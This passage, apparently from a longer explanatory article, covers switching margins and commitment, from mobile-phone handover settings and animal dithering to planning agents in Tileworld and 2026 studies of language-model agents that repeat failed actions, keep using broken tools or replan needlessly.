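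With an offset of 2 decibels (dB) and a hysteresis of 1 dB, the timer starts when the neighbour is 3 dB stronger and stops if its lead falls below 1 dB. After a handover, the old cell must be 3 dB stronger than the new one before the phone can switch back, if both cells use the same settings. The margin h is therefore the sum of the offset and the standard's hysteresis parameter. Because decibels are logarithmic, this margin is also proportional, and a 3 dB lead means the neighbour's signal has about twice the power.

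Operators can set the hysteresis from 0 to 15 dB and the offset from −15 to 15 dB, according to *Dynamic Modeling of Target Cell Location for Mobility Robustness Analysis* (2026). If the sum of the two is negative, the phone can move to a weaker cell. This helps a phone that is quickly leaving its current cell, but it also makes ping-pongs more likely. With a sum of −1 dB, two equally strong cells each meet the entry condition against the other, so the rule allows endless switching even without noise.

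The time-to-trigger guards against brief fluctuations by requiring the advantage to last. Unlike a dwell time, it runs before a switch, so it delays every handover, including necessary ones. *Handover Configurations in Operational 5G Networks* (2025) describes this trade-off in commercial networks, where a longer time-to-trigger makes ping-pongs less likely but can leave the phone with a poorer signal before the handover.

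In the same measurements, at least 98 per cent of A3 handovers led to a stronger signal, whatever settings the operator used. This is weak evidence that the settings were good, because the A3 rule normally requires the new cell to be stronger. The result also does not show whether an earlier handover would have been better.

*Data-Driven Design of 3GPP Handover Parameters with Bayesian Optimization and Transfer Learning* (Benzaghta, Ammar and colleagues, 2025) compared settings in a simulation of a real network in central London, with 30 cells at ten sites. Simulated phones moved along five streets at 3, 30 or 60 km/h. A return to the previous cell within one second counted as a ping-pong. A link failed if its quality fell below one threshold and did not rise above another within one second.

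The authors used two standard configurations as benchmarks:

| Configuration | Margin | Time-to-trigger | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-1 | 3 dB | 480 ms | Fewer ping-pongs |
| Set-5 | −1 dB | 40 ms | Fewer link failures |

They then used an optimisation program to search between these extremes for the settings with the lowest weighted sum of ping-pongs and link failures. When ping-pongs had nine times the weight of link failures, the best single setting for all cells produced 20 per cent fewer ping-pongs than set-1 at 3 km/h and 57 per cent fewer at 60 km/h. Separate settings for each cell increased these reductions to 35 and 73 per cent.

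Set-1 has the widest margin and the longest time-to-trigger the program could choose, so any better setting for all cells had to have a narrower margin, a shorter time-to-trigger, or both. The most cautious setting therefore did not produce the fewest ping-pongs. One likely reason is that a late handover can connect a phone to a cell it is about to leave. In 480 milliseconds, a phone moves 8 metres at 60 km/h but only 40 centimetres at 3 km/h.

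When link failures had nine times the weight of ping-pongs, the optimised settings kept signal quality close to that of set-5, reduced ping-pongs by 8 per cent at 3 km/h and 28 per cent at 60 km/h, and eliminated them at 30 km/h. Both benchmarks left room for improvement, at least in this simulation. Choosing between the two sets of weights still requires judging how much worse a link failure is than a ping-pong, just as using the cube-root rule requires a figure for the switching cost.

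The best settings also depended on the phone's speed. Settings the program tuned for 3 km/h increased ping-pongs eightfold at 30 km/h. Benzaghta and colleagues attribute this to the time-to-trigger, which must be shorter for faster phones, and recommend tuning for all three speeds together.

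## How do animals and planning agents avoid dithering between goals?

A hungry and thirsty animal faces much the same choice as a phone between two cells, but it also has to walk between its options. If it always serves whichever need is greater at the moment, it can spend most of its day walking between food and water. Researchers call this "dithering", alternating between goals so often that none is completed efficiently. An animal or software agent can avoid it by persisting with a goal even after another becomes slightly more pressing, but it also needs a way to give up a goal that is no longer worth pursuing.

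### A hungry and thirsty animal

Suppose food and water are ten minutes' walk apart. An animal's hunger and thirst each grow by 1 unit a minute, except that hunger falls by 5 a minute while it eats and thirst falls by 5 a minute while it drinks. The animal starts at the food with both needs at 100. It compares them once a minute and leaves for the other resource if that need is greater.

After one minute of eating, hunger is 95 and thirst is 101, so the animal sets off for the water. It arrives with hunger at 105 and thirst at 111. Two minutes of drinking bring thirst down to 101 while hunger rises to 107, so it walks back. From then on, it walks for ten of every twelve minutes. Both needs keep growing, and the animal eventually dies despite knowing where to find food and water.

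With a margin h, the animal leaves only when the other need is greater by h. Both needs grow equally during the walk, so the other need is still greater by h when the animal arrives, and the animal stays until that need is smaller by h. During the stay, the difference changes by a total of 2h at 6 units a minute, so each stay lasts h/3 minutes.

| Margin h | Length of each stay | Share of time eating or drinking | Change in combined need per hour |
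|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 minutes | 17% | +60 |
| 12 | 4 minutes | 29% | +17 |
| 30 | 10 minutes | 50% | −60 |
| 60 | 20 minutes | 67% | −120 |

A small margin only slows the decline, because the animal must spend a third of its time eating or drinking to keep up. A large margin lets the neglected need grow further before the animal switches. Thirst peaks at 115 with a margin of 30 and at 120 with a margin of 60.

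### Where the persistence comes from

Houston and Sumida (1985) proposed that animals persist because of positive feedback: performing an activity strengthens the tendency to continue it. In the simplest version, the tendency for the current activity gets a fixed bonus, h. Ludlow had earlier proposed that motives inhibit each other, so that only one activity occurs at a time. In the simplest version, the current activity reduces its rival's tendency by h.

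These two versions produce exactly the same behaviour, since in both the animal switches when the rival need leads by h. An observer cannot tell which mechanism is at work from the timing of switches alone. Biologists at first compared the two models by how well they reproduced observed behaviour, which is therefore a weak test.

The mechanisms differ if the inhibition depends on the strength of the current motive. If hunger suppresses thirst by a tenth of hunger's own strength, the margin is 10 units when hunger is at 100 but only 1 unit when hunger is at 10, so an animal that has nearly finished eating is easily drawn away to drink.

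The two mechanisms may also work together. In *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs*, Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues added mutual inhibition to a positive-feedback model and found that the simulated animal then chose better between two activities. This suggests that combining the mechanisms could benefit an animal, but it does not establish that real animals use both.

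A third explanation is that the animal takes the journey itself into account. It should then stay longer when the walk to the water is longer, whereas with a fixed bonus the length of a stay does not depend on the distance.

According to the marginal value theorem, a forager should leave a feeding place when its rate of gain there falls to its average rate for the whole trip, including travel. A longer journey lowers that average, so the forager should stay longer. Experiments on starlings support this prediction. Kacelnik (1984) trained parent birds to collect mealworms for their young from a dispenser and varied its distance from the nest. Cuthill (1985) made birds in a laboratory fly between two perches a set number of times before they could feed. The amount of food the birds took per visit varied with travel time as predicted.

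But these birds were satisfying only one need, so the experiments do not show how hunger competes with thirst. They also do not rule out positive feedback, because a bird that adjusted the strength of the feedback to the length of the journey would behave the same way.

### Latching onto a goal

Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2010), in *Flexible latching*, tested a simple form of persistence in software agents. They encountered the dithering problem while simulating the social life of primates. Their agents eat, drink, groom each other and explore. Eating and drinking share top priority, grooming comes next, and an agent explores when it has nothing more urgent to do.

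Each need has its own energy store, which loses 0.1 units per time step. A step of eating or drinking adds a net 1 unit to the relevant store. The agents move on a square map whose opposite edges join, and the longest journey takes 212 steps.

An agent without a latch looks for food when its food store drops below 200 and stops eating as soon as the store returns to 200. With a strict latch, it keeps eating until the store reaches a higher threshold, which is the same rule a thermostat uses.

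Rohlfshagen and Bryson counted the steps that agents spent on the four activities, excluding travel and searching. Agents without a latch spent 886 of 5,000 steps on them, all eating or drinking. An upper threshold of 210 raised the total only to 903. The ten extra units last 100 steps, which may not cover the walk to the water, so the agent can be hungry again before it finishes drinking. An upper threshold of 300 raised the total to 3,498, including 2,037 steps of exploring.

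The strict latch works badly when something interrupts the agent. Suppose an agent's food store is at 299 when the food disappears. The agent still counts as hungry, so it may walk 212 steps to another source, using 21 units on the way, to get the one unit it was missing.

The flexible version adds a third threshold between the other two. If an interruption comes when the store is above this threshold, the agent treats the need as satisfied and reconsiders its priorities. If the store is below it, the agent keeps looking for food. Without interruptions, the two latches behave identically.

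To compare them, Rohlfshagen and Bryson forced agents to leave their current source a set number of times while they were satisfying a need. These are the steps spent on the four activities, with an upper threshold of 300 and the middle threshold at 200:

| Interruptions | Strict latch | Flexible latch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,498 | 3,498 |
| 1 | 2,627 | 3,195 |
| 3 | 1,493 | 2,906 |
| 5 | 1,028 | 2,666 |

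With five interruptions, agents with the strict latch did little better than agents with no latch. Raising the middle threshold did not help the flexible latch, and raising it a lot made the agents explore much less. The simplest rule, persisting until something interrupts and then reconsidering, was therefore good enough.

The advantage was smaller in a second simulation, where food and water ran out and reappeared at random places. The totals were 2,131 with the strict latch and 2,697 with the flexible one. When the upper threshold was only 210, flexibility made no significant difference.

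Flexibility also reduced deaths when the authors set the thresholds too low for safety. With three interruptions, their measure of deaths fell by three quarters. They then let hunger and thirst interrupt each other whenever either store fell to a critical level. This cut the remaining deaths by more than half with two or three interruptions, but slightly increased deaths with one.

Even flexible agents lose time at each interruption, and more goals mean more possible interruptions. Rohlfshagen and Bryson therefore recommend giving an agent only a few top-level goals that compete in this way.

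### Plans that limit reconsideration

A planning agent also takes time to work out the best course of action, and the world may change enough in that time to make its answer wrong.

The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that intentions help people avoid dithering. An intention settles what to do, while a desire is only one consideration among many. Someone who intends to attend a meeting at one o'clock no longer debates whether to go and can work out how to get there. She ignores options that would make her miss the meeting and can plan the rest of her day around it. This works only if her intention is stable, meaning that she does not readily reconsider it. In Bratman's view, people usually keep or reopen an intention out of habit, and doing so is rational if the habit is reasonable to have.

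Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this account into a design for artificial agents. A filter compares each new option with the agent's existing plans. Compatible options go on to deliberation, where the agent weighs them against each other. The agent ignores incompatible options unless they meet override conditions, which identify options important enough to consider anyway. Even after considering such an option, the agent may decide to keep its plan.

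Bratman and colleagues give the example of a robot that repairs computer equipment. It sets out to fix a blank display by replacing the picture tube and brings a new tube along. They call the robot cautious when it reconsiders its plan in response to an incompatible option, and bold when it does not.

Caution helps if the robot finds that someone has turned the contrast down, since turning it up takes almost no effort. But if the robot finds that the old tube is repairable and deliberates at length, only to conclude that repair is slightly better than replacement, it would have done better to replace the tube and move on to its next job.

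Boldness can be worthwhile even when the robot misses a better option. For example, if a slightly better spare tube is lying next to the terminal, but comparing the two tubes would delay more important work, the robot is right to ignore the spare.

No override can get every case right, because it would have to predict whether deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, and an agent that could predict this would not need to deliberate. With a less sensitive override, the agent wastes less thought but misses more opportunities. The designer has to accept some errors of each kind, as when choosing the width of a margin. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override according to which error it notices more often.

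### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulated world for testing such designs. An agent moves around a grid with obstacles and scores points by pushing tiles into holes, which appear and disappear as it works. Its override uses a margin, so the agent considers a new hole only if it is worth over v points more than the current one.

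In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff tested how much commitment is best in a simpler Tileworld, where the agent only has to reach a hole to fill it. They compared a bold agent, which finished each plan before making another, with a cautious one that reconsidered at every step and an intermediate one that reconsidered after a fixed number of steps. They also varied how quickly the world changed and how long planning took.

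The bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious one wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. In a rapidly changing world, the cautious agent did better if planning took little time. It could abandon a hole that had disappeared and go after a new one, while the bold agent kept heading for the old one. When planning took a lot of time, the bold agent did better again.

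Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 units. The cautious agent plans before every step and arrives after 30. If holes typically last 20 units, the cautious agent will usually be too late, however well it chooses. If planning takes no time, both agents arrive after ten units, and the cautious agent can change course without losing time to planning.

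In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the test in a more complicated Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel and could earn extra points by matching tiles to holes of the same shape. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 speeds of change, with 51 runs of each combination. Her agents used the filter with an override, and the least committed ones stopped to weigh every change they noticed.

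The most committed agent scored higher than the least committed one at every speed, but the difference was modest and not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest speeds. It grew as the world sped up, then shrank. Pollack attributes this pattern to two opposing effects. In a slow world, few new options appear and there is usually time to consider them. In a faster world, hesitation hurts the agent more, but so does each missed opportunity, because the agent can complete only a small share of the available tasks.

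Pollack found no rate of change at which the cautious agent did better; the rate affected only the size of the committed agent's advantage. In Kinny and Georgeff's experiment, the environment determined which agent did better, and a designer may not know the environment in advance. The results may differ because Pollack's committed agent could still respond to a sufficiently important option, whereas a fully bold agent cannot. Stopping to think may also have reduced performance more in her experiment.

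### Choosing when to reconsider

An agent can instead decide as it works whether deliberating is worthwhile. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, adapted a method by Russell and Wefald that treats deliberation as an action with its own value. The agent estimates how much better its next action would be after deliberating and subtracts what it would lose through the delay. It deliberates if the result is positive and otherwise takes the next step of its current plan. For example, an agent that expects to gain 5 points from a new plan and lose 3 through the delay should deliberate.

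Schut and Wooldridge report that this agent outperformed agents with fixed policies in Tileworld. But it needs information about how its environment tends to change, and they assume that this pattern stays the same.

The estimate also has to take much less computation than deliberation, or it saves the agent nothing. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* describes a later version by Schut and co-workers that uses a very rough estimate. The agent divides its average distance from the squares on the board by its estimate of how many holes have appeared since it last deliberated. It reconsiders if its current target is further away than the result. With an average distance of 10 and two new holes, the result is 5, so an agent 8 steps from its target reconsiders and one 4 steps away does not.

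Cariani objects that this test ignores the value of the holes and how close the new ones are. He proposes that an agent should reconsider when an incompatible option looks good enough, judged by some feature the agent can check with almost no effort, such as a hole's points value in Tileworld.

### Reconsidering and switching

A threshold for reconsidering a plan is different from a margin for replacing it. Pollack and Ringuette's agent, for example, can use one measure to decide whether to deliberate and another to decide what to do. The override that triggers deliberation depends only on points. The more sophisticated version of deliberation divides a hole's points by the distance to the hole plus twice the distance from the hole to each tile needed to fill it.

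Suppose the override requires a lead of more than 20 points. The agent is heading for a 60-point hole that is 10 steps away and needs one tile, 5 steps from the hole. The value of this target is 60/(10 + 10), or 3. Two new holes then appear:

| New hole | Lead in points | Does the agent consider it? | Value | Better than the current target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 points, 20 steps away, tile 10 steps from the hole | 30 | Yes | 2.25 | No |
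| 70 points, 4 steps away, tile 3 steps from the hole | 10 | No | 7 | Yes |

The agent spends time on the first hole and keeps its plan. It never considers the second hole, which is more than twice as good as its current target.

Once the agent has decided to deliberate, the override no longer protects its plan. If it then picks the option with the highest value, it can still change direction between two nearly equal targets each time it reconsiders. To prevent this, the final comparison also needs a margin. Reconsidering at fixed intervals has the same weakness as a dwell time, because it limits how often the agent can switch but not how small an advantage can make it switch.

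A margin reduces false switches, while comparing options less often also reduces the time spent comparing. In the earlier example of noisy scores, two equally good options had a 50 per cent chance of a false switch per comparison with no margin, and 1.7 per cent with a margin of 0.3. If each comparison takes 30 seconds, an agent that compares them every ten minutes with no margin spends three minutes an hour comparing and makes about three false switches an hour. An agent that compares them every minute with the margin makes only about one false switch an hour, but spends half its time comparing. Comparing every ten minutes with the margin keeps the comparing time to three minutes an hour and reduces false switches to about one in ten hours, but the agent may take up to ten minutes to notice an option that beats the current one by more than the margin.

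## Do language-model agents change plans too often or too seldom?

The Tileworld agents stored their current plan separately, and a filter protected it from new options. An agent built on a language model usually has no such filter, and its plan is ordinary text that the model can follow, rewrite or ignore at each step. Studies from 2026 nevertheless give better evidence that such agents change plans too seldom than that they change them too often. In these studies, agents repeat actions that have failed or keep using tools that have stopped working.

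### A plan kept as text

In the simplest kind of language-model agent, a program sends the model a text, called the context, that contains the goal, the plan, and every action so far with its result. The model writes the next action, and the program carries it out, adds the result to the context, and repeats the cycle. The plan affects the next action only because the program includes it in the context each time. Some prompts explicitly make the plan optional. One prompt in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) instructs the agent to treat its plan as a hint and to ignore it if the situation requires something else.

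The program can instead ask the model for a complete plan and carry out the steps without consulting it again. The plan then persists even when it has obviously failed. In an example from *As Expected?* (2026), a robot that has to put a pear on a sofa fails to pick up the pear, drives to the sofa anyway and tries to put the pear down. The paper's remedy is to write down the expected result of an action in advance and to replan when the observed result contradicts it.

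A context has a maximum length, so during a long task the program eventually has to summarise or delete old messages, and the plan is often among the oldest. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) tested how much this matters, mainly with Llama-3.1-70B. They used ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent moves and uses objects by typing commands.

In one experiment, researchers asked the agent for a plan near the start of a task. They then replayed the same actions and results without the plan and compared the model's internal state just before each action. On a scale where 0 means no difference, the states with and without the plan differed by 0.453 at the first action after the plan and by only 0.110 at the second. This drop doesn't show that the model had forgotten the plan, because the replayed history still included actions the agent had chosen with the plan in view and its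 comments on them, which may have preserved much of the plan's content. With another model, Qwen3-32B, the difference grew as the task went on.

A separate test measured success when the program really did delete old messages. The agent attempted 30 tasks five times under each of four policies:

| What the context kept | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Everything | 56.7% |
| The instructions and the last four messages | 22.0% |
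| The same, plus the plan | 20.7% |
| The same, plus reminders of the plan when a detector called for them | 24.7% |

In *Plans Don't Persist* (Mehta and Datta, 2026), deleting old messages lowered success by 34.7 percentage points, and restoring the plan recovered almost none of the loss. The paper's first version attributed the fall to the loss of the plan, but the revised version withdraws this claim because the deletions also removed earlier actions and observations. An agent that no longer knows which cupboards it has searched will do badly even with its plan. Mehta and Datta no longer had the results for individual tasks, so they could not calculate margins of error.

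Reminders do help in some settings. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 attempts by SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to fix software, run with four different models. Periodic reminders reduced departures from the plan and improved success. However, a poor plan lowered success more than having no plan, so following a plan more closely helps only if the plan is good.

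### Telling revision from churn

An agent that abandons its plan may be doing the right thing, so counting changes of plan is not enough. The robot with the pear illustrates four kinds of behaviour that a study needs to separate:

| Behaviour | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful revision | The robot fails to grasp the pear and looks for it again | Success after something goes wrong, compared with an agent that keeps its plan |
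| Plan churn | It heads for the kitchen, turns towards the dining room and turns back, having learned nothing new | Returns to abandoned plans, and the time or money lost through them |
| Repetition of a failed action | It makes the same failed grasp ten times | Share of tasks with identical repeated actions |
| Premature commitment | It decides early that the pear is in the kitchen and keeps searching there after seeing it in the hall | Whether it changes course when shown evidence against its early choice |

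Some common measures mix these together. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent's loop rate as

1 − (number of different actions or states)/(number of steps).

A robot that repeats one action six times has a loop rate of 0.83, and one that alternates between two actions for six steps has a rate of 0.67. Both scores are high, although the first robot needs to change course and the second needs to stop switching. Several useful trips through the same door also raise a robot's loop rate.

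Measures of how closely an agent follows its plan have a similar weakness. If the agent revises its plan for a good reason, its later actions will no longer match the original plan, so they should be compared with the revised one.

### The cost of planning at every step

Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, compared two kinds of agent on questions that require several lookups. One chose each lookup after reading the result of the previous one. The other wrote a complete plan and revised it only when a lookup failed. Four of the five question sets used structured databases, and the fifth used Wikipedia articles. Each agent attempted all of the questions, about 3,000 in total, three times.

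The models were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and Gemini-3-Flash. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the two methods' accuracy differed by less than four percentage points. Complete plans were more accurate in two of the other three, by 15 and 17 points, both with Gemini-3-Flash. Step-by-step planning was more accurate in the third, by 10 points, with Qwen3-235B on the Wikipedia questions.

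Step-by-step agents typically read two to three times as many tokens as agents that make complete plans, mainly because the program resends the instructions and tool descriptions at every step. If these take up 5,000 tokens and a question needs six lookups, a step-by-step agent reads them six times, or 30,000 tokens, while an agent that plans once and revises once reads them twice, or 10,000 tokens. The difference was largest on the question set with the most tools, where GPT-5-mini read about 97,000 tokens per question step by step and 21,000 with complete plans.

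This is good evidence that frequent planning takes a lot of compute, but not that switching is harmful. The step-by-step agents never wrote a full plan that they could abandon, and Otani and colleagues did not count changes of direction. If these agents did switch more often, it made little difference to accuracy in most cases.

Where step-by-step planning did much worse, the agents often repeated identical calls. Gemini-3-Flash did so on 36 per cent of the questions in one database set, but on none when it used complete plans. On the Wikipedia questions, the figures were 46 and 6 per cent, rising to 67 and 14 per cent when the search tool used only the top result. Otani and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to reconsider its approach if it has to rewrite the whole remaining plan. But GPT-5-mini repeated calls on 40 per cent of the Wikipedia questions when planning step by step,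 and its accuracy was only one point lower than with complete plans.

These tasks were well defined, and the databases did not change. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could not see everything they needed. In one task, an agent had to reach a coin in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms were connected. Cautious agents planned only as far as they had seen, while bold ones guessed the missing connections, planned all the way to the coin and replanned when a move failed.

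Bold and cautious agents reached similar success rates with Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, but the bold agents made more failed moves. When the bold agents received statistics about which rooms were usually adjacent, they needed about 40 per cent fewer calls to the model than the cautious agents, but without the statistics they needed only slightly fewer. The cautious agents never received the statistics, so the 40 per cent reduction came from better information as well as longer plans. As in Tileworld, the better policy depends on the environment, and here it also depends on how much harm a failed move does.

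### What replanning throws away

An agent that replans can also discard arrangements that still work. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, tested this with travel itineraries in which a flight, hotel or attraction had become unavailable. They compared three methods:

- Full replanning used a language model to extract the traveller's requirements, then a conventional solver to build a new itinerary.
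- Plan repair used no language model. It replaced the part of the plan that had failed and widened the repair if that did not work.
- Editing used a language model to add, replace or delete individual items.

The table shows results for itineraries that could be rescued, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model. The shares kept are averages over successful revisions.

| Method | Success, one disruption | Itinerary kept | Success, several disruptions | Itinerary kept |
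|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning | 96% | 65% | 93% | 57% |
| Repair | 96% | 93% | 89% | 87% |
| Editing | 84% | 93% | 67% | 86% |

Replanning had the highest success rate when several things went wrong at once, and its lead was clearest over editing. When a flight, a hotel and an attraction all became unavailable, replanning rescued 46 of 50 itineraries and editing rescued 19. Its lead over repair is less certain. Replanning rescued 186 of the 200 itineraries with several disruptions and repair rescued 178, but repair ran out of time on 12 of the 200. When DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen 3.8 Flash replaced Gemini, replanning succeeded in about 85 per cent of cases, slightly less often than repair.

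Replanning made many unnecessary changes. In 346 cases with one disruption, both replanning and repair succeeded, but repair made one change in each while replanning made an average of 6.8. Each extra change might cost a traveller a cancellation fee, although Yuan and colleagues did not include such fees.

The language model is not to blame for this, because the solver chose the new itinerary and nobody had instructed the solver to stay close to the old one. Each case also involved only one round of disruptions, so the experiment cannot show whether an agent would keep revising its plan as new information arrived.

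Language models sometimes alter the sound parts of a plan when they repair it themselves. *Plan-and-Patch* (2026) examined plans that had failed partway through, with Qwen3-8B carrying out the steps. The planners were an ordinary language model and a diffusion model, which can regenerate a selected part of a text. In the ALFWorld test environment, only about 40 per cent of each planner's repaired plans were readable by the program and also left every completed step unchanged. In the TextCraft environment, the figures were 74 per cent for the ordinary model and 55 per cent for the diffusion model. The repaired plans started again from the beginning, so the altered steps did not necessarily undo any work.

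### Agents that keep using a broken tool

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether agents change plans too seldom. It adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. The agents handled scheduling tasks for 90 turns, with three groups of tools that did the same job under different names. Only one group was reliable at a time. The reliable group changed at set points, and agents could discover this only when tools failed.

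At turn 40, Ye split each run into separate branches. In one, the same tools stayed reliable. In another, a group that had never worked before became the reliable one. Because the branches shared the same history, any difference between them must come from the change or from chance. The middle columns show the share of turns that agents completed over the next 25 turns:

| Model | No change | New group becomes reliable | Windows with a single routine |
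|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 66% | 50% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 66% |

The last column gives Ye's measure of rigidity, the share of periods between changes in which an agent called the same set of tool groups on every turn when it called any. A fixed routine is a fault only if it leaves out the reliable group. After the change, Gemini called none of the working tools on 57 per cent of turns.

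Earlier events in the run affected how some models performed. When the tools from the start of the run became reliable again, MiMo completed 99 per cent of turns and GPT-5.5 completed all of them.

Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. With this instruction, the share of turns on which GPT-5.5 missed the working tools when a new group became reliable fell from 18 per cent to zero, and DeepSeek's share fell from 36 per cent to zero. Gemini's fell only from 61 to 52 per cent, and MiMo's rose from 34 to 44 per cent. The tools were simulated, and Ye ran each model only 16 times without the instruction and eight times with it.

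### Failures that an agent does not notice

An agent cannot respond to a failure that it has not detected. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a test called ToolMaze to separate detecting a failure from recovering from it. In some cases the failure produced an error message, while in others the tool returned a normal-looking result with wrong contents, such as a negative number of items in stock. Either kind of failure could be temporary, so that trying again would work, or permanent, so that the agent had to find another route or stop.

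They tested nine models on 400 tasks, first without failures and then with each kind. The models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1, MiniMax-M2.7 and three versions of Qwen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate without failures, at 77 per cent. Its results with failures were much worse, especially without a warning in the prompt that tools might fail:

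| Failure | Success without a warning | Success with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Error message, temporary | 49% | 76% |
| Error message, permanent | 27% | 40% |
| Wrong result, temporary | 6% | 28% |
| Wrong result, permanent | 6% | 25% |

The wrong results caused the most trouble, but they are weak evidence that agents keep to their plans too long, because an agent that accepts a false stock count has no reason to change its plan. The permanent errors are more relevant, because the agent receives an explicit message that its tool has failed. The nine models responded correctly to only 38 per cent of these on average, compared with 81 per cent of temporary errors. Repeating the action is the right response to a temporary error, so an agent that always tries again will do well on temporary errors and badly on permanent ones.

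Zhu and colleagues also report that agents got stuck in futile loops of trial and error on complicated tasks. Their measure of wasted effort does not separate these loops from other failures, because it gives every failed attempt the maximum score, whether the agent repeated one action or tried many different ones.

Larger models may not solve the problem. Among the six open-weight models (which anyone can download), a tenfold increase in size went with an 18-point rise in success on tasks without failures but only a 5-point rise in the recovery rate. Six models are too few to establish a trend.

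### Premature commitment is harder to show

In a second paper, *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) began by measuring whether an agent had settled on an interpretation, since an agent that settles early may be right. They ran an agent ten times on each of 100 questions and compared the model's internal states across runs at the fourth step. With Llama-3.1-70B, more similar states went with less variation in run length, a correlation of −0.35. They found the same pattern with Qwen-2.5-72B and Phi-3-Medium.

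Much of this is because runs that had found the same documents had similar states and went on to behave similarly. The measure also did not distinguish good commitments from bad ones, since the internal states were about as similar on 21 questions where the agent kept giving the same wrong answer as on 62 where it was usually right. Asking the agent to commit to a strategy made its behaviour less variable than adding irrelevant text of the same length did, but not more accurate.

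The experiments never tested whether an agent would change its mind when given evidence against its early choice. They therefore show that agents settle some questions early, but not that they settle them too early.

### Which failure is better documented?

Changing plans too seldom is the better-documented failure. Ye linked the loss of performance to a change that the agents should have followed, and Zhu and colleagues found poor recovery in a different test that included two of the same models. The evidence on changing plans too often is indirect. Frequent planning uses more tokens, and replanning can discard sound arrangements, but none of these studies measured the harm from an agent going back and forth between plans.

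These results don't show that too little change is more common, because most of the tests break something and then check whether the agent responds. Such tests are much better at detecting agents that fail to change than agents that change without a reason. Ye's runs without a change are an exception. The same tools had been reliable for the 25 turns before the branch, yet in the 25 turns after it GPT-5.5 still sent about half of its calls to other groups. It usually called them alongside the reliable tools, so it wasted calls but still completed 98 per cent of turns. To detect churn, a study would have to leave the agent's plan sound, offer it alternatives of nearly equal value and count how often it switched.

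The results may also be out of date for the best models. Mehta and Datta mainly used Llama 3.1, from 2024. The tests of tool failure used much newer models, including GPT-5.5, but by October 2026 developers had released stronger ones that none of these studies covers.

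## Would a required margin of improvement stabilise an AI agent?

An agent built on a language model could keep its plan until another beats it by a set margin, just as a supervisor keeps its controller. The margin would prevent many switches caused by errors in how the agent scores plans. It would not guarantee that switching stops, because the finite-switching lemma assumes a fixed set of candidates and the agent can always write another plan.

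### The rule as an algorithm

Each time the agent reconsiders, it would:

1. List the steps of its current plan that remain, starting from the present situation.
2. Score those steps and every challenger with the same evaluator and the same information.
3. Take the best challenger's score and subtract the incumbent's score and the cost of switching.
4. Switch if the result is greater than h, and otherwise carry on.

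The evaluator might be a language model that scores plans out of 100, or a program that estimates how long they will take. The cost of switching includes anything spent on the switch itself, such as a cancellation fee.

Suppose a programming agent expected its plan to take three hours and has worked on it for two, so one hour remains. Another approach would take 50 minutes, plus 5 minutes to undo half-finished changes. Switching would save 5 minutes, so with a required margin of h = 15 minutes, the agent keeps its plan. If it had compared the 50 minutes with the original three hours, it would have switched, abandoning two hours of useful work to save 5 minutes.

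The program that runs the agent has to store the current plan, since the agent can't re-score a plan that has dropped out of its context. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) tested an agent with an external store of its commitments on a game from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. With the store, the agent never abandoned its plan. Without it, the measured abandonment rate was 100 per cent, but this figure comes from only two runs.

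### A margin for a robot's planner

*The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) proposes nearly the same rule for a robot navigating a grid. In its example of plan churn, the robot recalculates its route at every step while the estimated costs of a few squares fluctuate by about 1 per cent. Several routes cost almost the same, so the robot keeps changing the first few moves of its plan for almost no gain.

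Howard's remedy is to accept a new route only if it is cheaper by a margin. For a robot that delays moving while it looks for tiny improvements, he adds a switching cost:

new cost + switching cost ≤ current cost − margin.

He suggests a margin of 1 or 2 per cent of the cost of the whole journey. The robot also carries out the first few steps of an accepted route before it reconsiders, which is a form of dwell time. It can reconsider sooner if there is a safety risk, an important new observation or an unusually large gain.

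The margin should work in his example. Suppose two routes each cross 20 squares that cost 1 each, and the costs of three squares on each route flicker by 1 per cent. Each total moves by at most 0.03, so the two differ by at most 0.06. A 1 per cent margin on a total of 20 is 0.2, so the flicker alone never makes the robot change route.

Whether the margin works as well in a real planner is unknown. Howard lists ways to measure its effect, such as the number of replans per minute, but gives no results for them. His only simulation concerns a different fault, in which a robot avoids squares it associates with bad experiences. In one case it took 12 moves to reach food that was 10 moves away. A margin would not have helped, because the robot's scores were consistently biased and it was not wavering between routes.

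*Eureka* (2026) describes a system of agents for scientific research that also uses hysteresis. The system has one threshold for promoting a specialised agent and a lower one for returning to general-purpose execution.

### Choosing the best of many challengers

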